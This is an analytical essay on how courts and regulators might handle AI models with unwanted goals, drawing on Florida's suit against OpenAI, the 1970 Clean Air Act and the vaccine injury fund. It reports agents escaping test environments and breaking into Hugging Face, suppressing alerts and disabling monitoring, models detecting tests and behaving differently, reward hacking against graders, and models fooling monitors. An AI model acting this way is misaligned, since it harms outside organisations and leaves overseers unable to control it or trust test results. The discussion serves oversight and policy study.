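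Florida has a stronger argument for a halt if it relies on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, than if it relies only on people not knowing how the model works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and regulators approve medicines whose mechanism is uncertain if trials show that they are safe enough. Trials can justify approval without an explanation because a drug acts the same way inside a trial and outside it. Tests are less reliable evidence of safety for a model that may detect them and behave differently.

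The state also relies on incidents, including the break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that the motion cites tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating. Most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm. A count that mixes harmless attempts to bypass a monitor with real intrusions is weak evidence of how dangerous the next model would be.

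Florida's motion is in some tension with its complaint, which accuses OpenAI of concealing its product's dangers, because the motion quotes OpenAI's leaders warning the public about dangers. The two can be reconciled, since a parent who reads that ChatGPT is safe may never hear what Altman told the Security Council. But the leaders were mostly talking about more capable future models, and their warnings do not prove that the chatbot already on sale was dangerous to the consumers Florida says OpenAI deceived. And if public warnings become grounds for an injunction, other companies' lawyers will advise directors to keep quiet about risks.

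### The choice to train and sell

OpenAI might answer that it never chose its models' unwanted goals. One objection is that the company chose to train models by a method known to produce such goals, to give them tools, and to sell them. On this view, consumer-protection remedies apply to OpenAI as they did to Amazon.

The objection is right about the decisions to train and to sell, both of which OpenAI can reverse, as it did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The objection also grows stronger over time, because a developer that trained a model in 2022 could plead surprise at behaviour that a developer training one after the Hugging Face attack had good reason to expect. The choice is even clearer in some of Florida's examples, where OpenAI's agents reached the internet from test environments that the company had failed to seal. Engineers could seal those environments without changing the model's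 weights.

Florida's product liability law also gives developers less room to argue that they cannot fix a defect than the law of many other states does. Elsewhere, plaintiffs who claim a design defect often have to show that a safer design was feasible, which would be hard if nobody knows how to build a model without the fault. Florida's Supreme Court declined to require this in the asbestos case *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). Plaintiffs there can instead argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. OpenAI disputes that product liability law applies. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company made this argument in three suits over the university shooting, telling a federal court that ChatGPT is not a product.

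But Amazon could change its button and keep Prime, whereas OpenAI can undo its choice only by giving up the whole model. A court that treats the sale as the wrongful act therefore has to decide whether the model does more harm than good, a much larger question than whether a button misleads.

The law does not normally treat every foreseeable harm as chosen. Carmakers know that some of their customers will die in crashes, but courts ask whether the car was reasonably safe, not whether the company could have declined to make cars. So the objection defeats "we could not help it" as a defense against an order to pay or to withhold a model, but it doesn't make an order to repair a model easier to obey.

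### Whether one company should bear the order

Uthmeier invited OpenAI to join his request, but the company did not. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. He added that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". When California sued in November, he said the state had singled out OpenAI over a challenge every major laboratory had identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

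This is a weak defence to a claim of negligence. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire trade may lag behind in adopting a precaution. Tug owners could buy a radio in a shop, though, so the principle applies easily to precautions that exist, such as sealing a test environment, but poorly to a repair that no laboratory has developed.

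Pusateri's point is stronger as an objection to the remedy. If Florida halts OpenAI and its rivals carry on, much of the work and many of the researchers may move to companies with the same problem. Pachocki's call for "broader interventions" supports OpenAI here more than it supports Florida. But only OpenAI and Altman are defendants, so the Highlands County judge cannot bind Google or Anthropic in this case. If courts adopted OpenAI's argument as a general rule, it would defeat every suit against a single developer until legislators act.

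More states have sued anyway. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender the profits from them. He also relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. In October the company reported that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns* (Konnath, 2026) describes a suit that Oregon filed the day after California's. Counting the eight suits of 14 October, at least 11 states have now sued OpenAI.

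### How far a Florida judge can reach

Uthmeier relies on a provision of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act that makes an injunction "effective throughout the state". Tom's Hardware infers that the order would have no force beyond Florida. That limit would hardly matter for minors' accounts, but it could undermine a halt to development, because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and can train a model in any state. American courts can sometimes control what a defendant does elsewhere, so the order might still reach beyond Florida, but a county judge would need a clear legal basis for halting work across the country.

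The Act's scope is a further obstacle. It forbids unfair and deceptive conduct in "trade or commerce", which it defines as activities such as advertising, offering and providing goods or services. Training a model that has not yet been offered to anyone is at best a borderline case. Florida could fall back on its claims of negligence and public nuisance, but it would then normally have to show, among other things, that irreparable harm would follow without a temporary injunction. Uthmeier argues that under the Act he needs to show only a "clear legal right", by proving that he is likely to win.

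A narrower order would avoid much of this. Florida could ask the court to forbid OpenAI to offer, within the state, any model developed without independent approval. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) is a loose precedent. In that case, the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in tiny pens, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. But that rule was a statute, and a judge might hesitate to create a similar one by injunction. OpenAI could also comply by leaving Florida, and its agents could still break into other companies' computers from elsewhere.

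California has less trouble reaching OpenAI, because the company is based there. All the states face opposition from the federal government. An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 called for a single national standard in place of "50 discordant state ones", according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's consumer law, but Congress could override one by statute. No ruling on Florida's motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

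The case tests an argument by Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University. In *Strong Consumer Protection is an Inalienable Defense for AI Safety in the United States* (2025), she argues that existing consumer laws can push companies to build safer AI if governments enforce and strengthen them. She considers it valuable to pursue new laws written for AI, but says they are hard to draft and easy to evade. Older statutes already apply to AI companies, and Americans are quick to sue.

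Florida's case partly supports Booth's argument. The state had no law for licensing models, yet within four months of suing, it had used a 1970s statute to put the question of a halt before a judge. Such statutes are well suited to the orders about advertising and children. But consumer law protects people who buy or use a product, and the victims of an escaped agent may have done neither. Incentives to design safer systems also work only as far as designers know how to make them safer. Booth's argument therefore holds better for the first five orders Uthmeier requested than for the sixth.

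### Who would approve a model, and by what test

In *Remedies for Robots* (2019), the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey explain why injunctions suit learning systems badly. A court writes its orders for people who understand them and fear punishment for contempt. A machine responds only to its code and training, and engineers may not know how to translate an order into either. The paper's opening example is a drone that engineers trained to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it strayed outside, someone switched it off and carried it back in, so it learned to leave the circle as a short cut. A court order to keep the drone inside would not have helped the engineers find their mistake.

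Lemley and Casey add that placing the duty on the company solves only part of the problem, because its staff may not fully control what the system does. The sixth order Uthmeier requests initially avoids this difficulty by requiring people to do something they can do, which is wait for approval. But whoever gives the approval must then decide what a safe model would look like. Press accounts of the motion mention neither an approver nor a test.

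The reports also differ on when OpenAI would need approval. WLRN reports that the order would cover developing a model, while La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* relays Bloomberg Law's reading that OpenAI would need approval before launching one. Before training, the approver could examine only a plan, a set of computers and a monitoring system. An approver who waited until launch could test the model itself, but by then it may already have escaped from a test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

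The approver should probably judge different things at each stage. Before training, it could check whether the computers are properly isolated and whether staff can stop a run quickly after an alarm. Both can be checked, and METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's monitoring in much this way. Before launch, the approver would have to judge the model's behaviour, which is harder because a model may act differently when it recognizes a test. Requiring proof at either stage that a model has no unwanted goals would amount to a permanent ban, because no one can supply that proof.

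Few organisations could do the work of approving models. Britain's AI Security Institute answers to another government, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of an administration that opposes state rules. METR and Redwood are small. Any organisation that approved a model might be sued if the model caused harm, so it would be tempted to refuse every time. A judge could reduce that temptation by asking the organisation only to report on specific questions and making the final decision themselves, though few judges would feel equipped to do so.

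### Whether anyone could still look for the repair

Read literally, the order might also forbid repairs, because fine-tuning a model to stop hiding its mistakes produces a new set of weights, which is arguably a new model. Under the order, OpenAI could not have trained a successor to GPT-6.1 Astra without first finding someone to approve it. The halt might also be long, since a temporary injunction normally lasts until judgment, and the Amazon case took more than two years even to settle.

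A judge could exempt training meant only to correct a fault, but the exemption would be hard to police because the same methods make models both safer and more capable. A limit on computing would be simpler to enforce, since an inspector could check the number of chips and the hours they ran. OpenAI could keep adjusting existing models with small training runs, while large runs waited for approval. Anthropic's automated researchers needed only about 2,400 examples for their best version of Claude Opus 4.8, so much repair work would fit under such a limit. But the o3 model's attention to its grader grew over a long course of reinforcement learning, and researchers limited to short runs might never see that kind of fault appear.

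Researchers outside OpenAI could continue their work during a halt, as many of the experiments on hidden misbehaviour used open-weight models. But some faults may occur only in the most capable systems, which outsiders cannot study without the company's help. The judge could order OpenAI to stop large training runs and also give independent researchers access to GPT-6 Astra. This would slow the search for a repair much less than a halt alone.

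The effect on OpenAI's own research is harder to predict. The company would still earn money from the models it already sells, and could spend it on research aimed at ending the halt. It would have good reason to do so if the approver had said in advance what result would be enough. If no result would be enough, the money would be better spent on an appeal.

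## The 1970 Clean Air Act: requiring a repair that did not yet exist

On 31 December 1970 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require a 90% cut in two exhaust pollutants from 1975 models, which no carmaker could then achieve. Lawyers call such a rule a technology-forcing standard, because it sets a limit that existing technology cannot meet, so firms have to invent a way to meet it. Equitable Growth (2016), a research organisation, considers the Act probably the most famous American example.

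### Why Congress stopped waiting

Since 1965 federal law had allowed limits on car exhaust, but only as strict as existing technology could meet, so a company that invented nothing had little to fear. *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., recounts this history. In 1967 the secretary responsible for the limits testified that the technology "has tended to meander along" until regulation sped it up. Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. Congress therefore had good reason to be sceptical of the industry's claims that something was impossible.

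The two pollutants were hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide (a poisonous gas). In June 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the 90% cut into limits in grams per mile and specified how to test cars against them. A car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. A tighter standard for a third group of pollutants, nitrogen oxides, was to follow in 1976.

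| Limit for new cars, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 models | 3.4 | 39.0 |
| Ford's proposal for 1975 | 1.6 | 19.0 |
| Interim limits suggested by the National Academy of Sciences | 1.1 | 8.2 |
| 1975 models, under the Act | 0.41 | 3.4 |

A carmaker could not sell a model that failed certification. But Congress also provided what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". A company could ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, and the agency could agree only if:

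- the suspension was essential to the public interest, or to public health and welfare;
- the company had made all good-faith efforts to comply;
- the company had established that effective technology was not available in time;
- neither a continuing study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information indicated that it was available.

### One car out of 500

In spring 1972 Volvo, Ford, General Motors, Chrysler and the truck maker International Harvester applied for suspensions. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles, many of them with catalytic converters, which turn pollutants in the exhaust into less harmful gases. Only one vehicle, a Chrysler, had met both limits, and only if the agency ignored some high readings that it blamed on engine faults. That car had not been driven 50,000 miles. The National Academy had concluded that the technology was not yet available, although the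 larger companies might have it in time.

The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused all five applications because he predicted that the companies could comply. His staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles and multiplied them by a "deterioration factor" to estimate its emissions at 50,000 miles. At 4,000 miles the Chrysler emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. With the agency's factor of 0.67, it would emit 0.18 grams at 50,000 miles, well within the limit. But a factor below 1 means that a car gets cleaner as it ages. The National Academy had used a factor of 2.5, which would put the same car at 0.68 grams, well over the limit.

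The agency had even less evidence for General Motors, because the company had mostly tested another kind of converter. The staff measured the untreated exhaust of a General Motors engine and assumed that converters tested mainly on Fords would clean it equally well.

The appeals court agreed that the agency could rely on technology the companies were still developing, since they had time to improve it before production began. But it held that the companies' test results were enough to show that the technology was unavailable unless the agency showed that its own prediction was reliable. The agency had not done so, and the court gave it 60 days to reconsider its decision and allowed it to set interim limits.

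The judges reached this view partly by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. If the EPA granted a year's delay that the companies did not need, the extra pollution would be small, because the 1974 limits had already cut hydrocarbons by 80% and carbon monoxide by 69% from uncontrolled levels. If it refused and the companies then failed to meet the limits, production might collapse, or the agency would have to relax the limits at the last minute. Relaxing them that late would punish Ford, which seemed to be ahead, because it would already have fitted expensive equipment that made its cars perform worse, while General Motors would get easier limits.

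Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not the method. He wrote that he did not know enough about deterioration factors to decide whether the agency's statistics were valid, and he doubted that judges should try. He would have required the agency to let opponents challenge its assumptions before it decided. Scientists and the public could then have judged the answers.

### Converters came, but cleaner engines did not

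The EPA issued a new decision on 11 April 1973. The deadline for the full cut was later postponed, but the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits the Act with bringing in the "two-way" catalytic converter, which treats hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, in 1975. A "three-way" version that also treats nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, reports that pollution per mile from new US vehicles has fallen by more than 99% since standards began in 1967. Many later rules contributed to that fall, so not all of it can be attributed to the 1970 law.

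The carmakers could not have done this without the oil companies, because lead in petrol damages converters. The EPA therefore had to make unleaded fuel available too. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the start of the move away from leaded petrol to 1974, when the agency required unleaded fuel for new cars with converters.

The law did, however, fall short of Congress's expectation that it would push carmakers into studying new kinds of engine. Many experts thought the piston engine too dirty to fix, but the companies had invested billions of dollars in it, and they put most of their effort into converters. A converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine, so the engine itself can stay as dirty as before. The law allowed this because it limited tailpipe emissions and let companies choose the technology.

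Volkswagen later exploited a different weakness, the reliance on a test. It sold diesel cars with a "defeat device", software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. The cars passed without the repair that the limits were meant to bring about. But an inspector could still find the difference by measuring a car's emissions on an ordinary road.

A model that can tell when it is being tested could pass its tests in a similar way. But Volkswagen installed its software, whereas a developer may not know that its model behaves differently under test. A regulator can punish a company for installing a defeat device, but it would be harder to justify punishing a developer for a tendency it had not detected, unless the developer had neglected to look for it.

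### What a forcing standard would need for unwanted goals

The Act's history suggests that a technology-forcing standard needs a limit inspectors can measure, a penalty companies expect to be enforced, relief for companies that try in good faith to comply, and research that could plausibly succeed. A standard requiring developers to remove a model's unwanted goals would meet some of these conditions better than others.

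Measurement is the worst problem. Congress could order a 90% cut in car pollutants only because instruments could detect them. An inspector can collect a car's exhaust in a bag and weigh the pollutants, but can only infer a model's goals from its behaviour or internal signals, and there is no unit for setting a limit on those goals.

A legislature could instead limit what a model does, much as it can limit what comes out of a tailpipe. Suppose a law allowed an agent no more than one unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems per million tasks, and a developer's agent made 50. The developer could comply by cutting off most network access and adding monitors that stop suspicious actions. These controls would work like a catalytic converter, making the public safer without anyone having to find the goal behind the intrusions. But unlike a converter, which is bolted to the car, the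 controls are separate from the model's weights. If someone stole the weights and ran the model without the controls, it might go back to 50 intrusions per million tasks.

An action limit also misses a model that rarely acts on its unwanted goal or hides it when it does, because both the developer and the regulator would count few such actions.

A ban on selling new models would probably be a more believable threat against an AI developer than it was against the car industry. The D.C. Circuit thought the EPA would never shut the carmakers down, because about one in seven American jobs depended on car production and the law's main sponsor had said that Congress would step in first. The companies still fitted converters, perhaps because none could safely bet on a rescue while its rivals were preparing to comply. An AI company barred from selling its next model can keep selling the old one,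 as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so a government could enforce the ban without closing the company. National rivalry makes the threat less believable. Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that President Trump rejected calls to slow down, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". Developers may therefore reasonably expect the government to relax any limit that holds American companies back.

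The one-year suspension is the part of the Act most worth copying. An AI law could give more time, under interim limits on what models may do, only to developers that had done serious research, opened their work to outsiders and still failed. But if one developer made its agents slower and safer to meet a deadline and the regulator then relaxed the limit because a rival had failed, the first developer would have lost customers for nothing. The judges worried about the same problem under the Act and saw no remedy for it there. A regulator could reduce the problem by announcing the interim limits at the start, so that companies know how far the requirements might be relaxed.

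The court's comparison of mistakes might also come out differently for AI. Delay did limited damage in 1973 because it meant only a year of somewhat dirtier cars. If an unrepaired model's worst failure is a few intrusions that the developer can pay for, the same reasoning favours giving the developer time. But if the worst failure is irreversible, wrongly granting more time would do far more harm than wrongly refusing it, and the developer should have to prove its case.

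Carmakers in 1972 were closer to a repair than AI developers are with hidden goals. They had a working type of device and at least one car close to the target, and they could measure whether each change helped. Training methods that reduce a known, measurable fault have reached roughly that stage, since Anthropic's automated researchers improved scores on all ten faults they tackled. Nobody has a comparable prototype that removes a hidden goal and shows that it is gone. A forcing standard would therefore suit visible faults and better containment now. For hidden goals, a law could at least copy the Act's independent study by having a scientific body report regularly on whether a repair has become feasible.

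### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

A safety case avoids some of this difficulty because it does not require a repair. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why their systems do not pose unacceptable risk.

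OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper proposed that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, but OpenAI called these "an aspirational north star" and doubted they could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Each new level of ability brings unprecedented complications.

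The guidelines cover the training itself, the computers around it and the people in charge. Among other things, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that a developer should:

- review its training data and avoid rewarding a model for exploiting the scoring;
- hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach it to evade monitoring;
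- track how often the model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block the work if it does so too often;
- have models try to break out of the research computers, to find weaknesses before a training run does;
- store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter;
- monitor agents live, with alarms that can pause a run automatically.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of finished models inside or outside the company. OpenAI's own practice was narrower than the rule it proposed, since Altman said the company prepares safety cases before "certain" reinforcement learning runs that it expects to significantly increase a model's abilities.

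OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, said that safety cases were now among the company's processes. The company also admitted that "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment is the effort to make a model behave as its developer intends. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on isolating and monitoring its models during training. So a safety case can succeed while the model still has an unwanted goal, just as a car with a dirty engine could pass if it had a good converter.

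An argument built on several layers of protection can look stronger than it is. If isolation fails in one run out of 1,000, monitoring misses one escape in 100, and the two failures are unrelated, an unnoticed escape happens once in 100,000 runs. But a model skilled enough to break the isolation may also be skilled enough to fool the monitor. If it always fools the monitor when it escapes, the true figure is one in 1,000. A good safety case would have to show that the layers do not fail together, which is the area where a developer has the least experience.

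### What critics said

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought the guidelines would put the industry "miles ahead" if OpenAI carried them out in full, but he did not think that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wanted OpenAI to treat attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This is a good suggestion because a count of successful attempts mostly measures the safeguards, and counting blocked attempts too would bring a regulator a little closer to measuring the model itself.

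Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected to what he read as OpenAI's position, that its reinforcement learning must go ahead while the company tries to minimise incidents. He argued that companies are normally expected to guarantee that they won't interfere with other people's systems, and to train only on that condition, and that if the guarantee is hard to give, that is the company's problem. thezvi replied that some expected damage could be acceptable if it was limited and OpenAI paid for it, but not if it could be catastrophic.

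Most businesses already operate under Heelan's rule. A demolition firm may not knock down a neighbour's wall, even if it tried to minimise the risk. Requiring an absolute guarantee, however, might stop all training of advanced models, since even the best-isolated computer could have an undiscovered flaw. Stopping training is acceptable if the possible damage is unlimited, but disproportionate if it only prevents small intrusions that money could put right. A workable rule probably has to set a tolerable probability for each size of harm, and OpenAI's critics have reason to want someone other than OpenAI to choose those probabilities.

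David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he argued in an October essay that AI companies should work like nuclear plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human errors. He did not think new rules would be enough without a change of culture. A company in a hurry can produce a thorough safety case and still ignore the doubts it contains, much as OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' concerns.

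### Who would judge a safety case

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run. The Safety Advisory Group may also review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. thezvi would also give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto, so that approval does not depend on one level of management. All of these people belong to the company or its parent foundation, and many stand to lose if a run stops.

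On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its safeguards from the inside. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity during training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

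Apollo's task comes closest to judging a safety case on unwanted goals. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. The fourth supports the others, because finding no such behaviour is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed it.

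Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of assessors but judged that their access fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September. The assessors can criticise a safety case, but the role OpenAI described does not include approving one.

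A judge also needs a standard. In a September proposal for international rules, OpenAI argued that common standards could define what counts as "high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* reports that the company said the standards would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements.

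By 1 December Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had gone further. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2.

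Perplexity would be a poor equivalent of grams per mile. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. They also do not capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, so a developer could improve its model's abilities considerably without crossing a threshold. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Even a perfect figure would only establish when a safety case is due, not whether the case is good enough.

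Altman and Brockman's other idea is more promising. They want the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. An outside body could plant 1,000 examples of known misbehaviour among an agent's records and count how many the monitors catch. An inspector could measure compliance with a rule that they must catch at least 990. The planted examples would still differ from misbehaviour that a model was trying to hide, so the rule would need regular updating, and the developer should not see the examples in advance.

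The two opinions in the International Harvester case suggest how a court might review such a decision. A safety case for a training run is a prediction about an unfinished model, just as the EPA's formula was a prediction about cars that nobody had built. The majority's rule would require the developer to show that its method of prediction is reliable. The developer could record its forecasts before each run, such as how often agents will try to escape, and compare them with what happened. Bazelon's approach would require the developer to answer informed opponents before the run starts. Judges would not need to understand reinforcement learning to see that the developer had left a question unanswered. The two approaches work well together, though both would require sharing details that a developer prefers to keep secret.

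The harder question is who sets the limit. In the 1970s, Congress set it, the EPA wrote the test, the National Academy reported on feasibility, and judges reviewed the result. Carmakers held none of these roles. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body for advanced AI by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could write a common format for safety cases quickly, because its members know the technology. But the companies would be helping to write the standard for their own models, and the proposal from Altman and Brockman leaves open how anyone would enforce it and what role governments would have.

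## Vaccine injuries: compensation for harm that could not be designed out

The Clean Air Act gave carmakers a deadline to meet with technology that did not yet exist. Congress faced a similar problem in 1986 with childhood vaccines, which in rare cases caused injuries that manufacturers did not know how to prevent. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act kept the vaccines on sale and created a fund for injured people, financed by a tax on every dose. In return, it protected manufacturers from most lawsuits. The fund compensates people even if no one could have prevented their injuries, whereas Amazon's refunds were for harm caused by pages it could have redesigned.

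### Products that nobody knows how to make safe

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect: a manufacturing mistake, an inadequate warning and a bad design. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many courts follow, published a rule of strict liability for defective products, which makes sellers pay for harm whatever precautions they took. Comment k, a note to the rule, makes an exception for products that are "quite incapable of being made safe for their intended and ordinary use". Their sellers escape strict liability if they prepare the product properly and give a proper warning. The comment's leading example is the early rabies vaccine, which often did serious damage but was worth taking because untreated rabies killed. The U.S. Supreme Court quotes the comment in full in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the main case on vaccine liability.

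An AI developer that cannot remove an unwanted goal from its model might claim the same exception. It would have a reasonable argument against a customer who bought the model after reading about the fault. But the exception assumes that the person at risk also gets the benefit, as when a patient bitten by a rabid dog weighs the vaccine against the disease. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, that company has gained nothing from the agent and has had no warning.

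Courts disagreed about comment k. Some required manufacturers to show in each case that no safer design was feasible, and others exempted all prescription drugs that came with adequate warnings. The Institute's 1998 test for design defects required plaintiffs to identify a safer alternative design, a requirement that Florida's Supreme Court rejected in the asbestos case. According to Sharkey's *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), few courts have adopted that test, and most weigh a design's risks against its usefulness.

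### Lawsuits over a vaccine that worked

Before routine vaccination, whooping cough killed about 4,000 people a year in the United States, most of them infants. By the 1980s it killed about 12 a year. Most children received DTP, a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (the medical name for whooping cough). The pertussis part was a whole-cell vaccine, meaning it contained whole killed bacteria. It often caused fever and occasionally a seizure, and in the 1970s parents began to blame it for lasting brain damage.

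Between 1978 and 1981, families filed nine product liability suits against manufacturers of the DTP vaccine. By the mid-1980s they were filing more than 200 a year. Two of the three American manufacturers stopped making the vaccine, and when the third, Lederle Laboratories, had production problems in 1984, the country ran short. Lederle estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. If that was even roughly right, it could never have paid, and most of the families would have recovered little even if they had won.

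Many of the families may also have been wrong to blame the vaccine. In 2006 the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues examined 14 patients who had developed severe epilepsy and brain damage soon after vaccination, and found that 11 had a mutation in a gene already linked to that kind of epilepsy. Lawsuits that blame chatbots for delusions raise a similar difficulty, since some of the users would have become ill anyway.

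### How the fund works

A claim under the 1986 Act proceeds as follows.

1. The injured person files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims. The opponent is the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), not the manufacturer.
2. A special master, an officer who acts much like a judge, compares the injury with the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists vaccines, the injuries associated with each, and how soon symptoms should appear. If the case matches the Table, the law presumes that the vaccine was the cause, and the government has to prove otherwise. If it does not match, the claimant has to prove causation.
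3. A successful claimant receives medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is $250,000. The fund also pays lawyers for reasonable claims that fail.
4. The claimant accepts the result or rejects it and sues the manufacturer, within limits. About 99.8% of successful claimants have accepted.

Claimants do not have to show that the vaccine was defective or that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer only has to be able to pay the tax, usually 75 cents a dose, which it normally adds to the price.

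*Data & Statistics* (2026), published by HRSA, the federal agency that runs the programme, reports that by August 2026 the fund had paid out about $5.6 billion since 1988, including legal fees. The court had decided 26,670 petitions and awarded compensation in 13,310 of them, about half. Between 2006 and 2024, manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines, and 11,050 of the petitions filed in that period led to compensation, or about two for every million doses. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which HHS did not conclude that the vaccine caused the injury, so this rate probably overstates the harm.

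The programme is slower than Congress intended. The Act gives a special master 240 days in most cases, but decisions take two to three years on average. There are eight special masters, the most the law allows. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, notes that the $250,000 limit has not changed since the programme began, although prices have more than doubled. A lack of money does not explain these problems, since the fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025 and had earned more from interest ($169 million) than from the tax ($131 million) in the preceding year.

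A second federal programme covers vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies, including COVID-19 vaccines, and their makers are also largely immune from lawsuits. But HHS staff decide the claims, claimants cannot appeal to a court, and the programme does not pay for lawyers. Most claimants have no injury table to rely on. By March 2026 the programme had decided 6,827 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and found 95 eligible for compensation, or 1.4%. Some of those claims were surely weak, as in the older programme, but the details of a fund matter a great deal, and an AI developer that asked for immunity in exchange for one could be offering the public something much closer to this programme than to the older one.

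### How the Supreme Court read "unavoidable"

The 1986 Act protects a manufacturer if the vaccine carried proper warnings and the injury came from side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared." For two decades it was unclear whether a family could still argue that a better design would have avoided the side effect.

Hannah Bruesewitz received Lederle's DTP vaccine in April 1992, when she was six months old. Within 24 hours she began to have seizures, and she had more than 100 in the next month. A special master rejected her parents' claim, and in 2005 they sued Wyeth, which had bought Lederle, over the vaccine's design. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to two, that the Act barred all such claims.

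Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that any side effect would be avoidable if a hypothetical vaccine without the harmful ingredient counted as an alternative. No manufacturer would then be protected, so he concluded that Congress must have meant side effects that were unavoidable with the design the manufacturer actually used. He added that Congress had other ways to improve designs, since HHS has a duty to promote vaccines with fewer side effects and the FDA can revoke a vaccine's licence.

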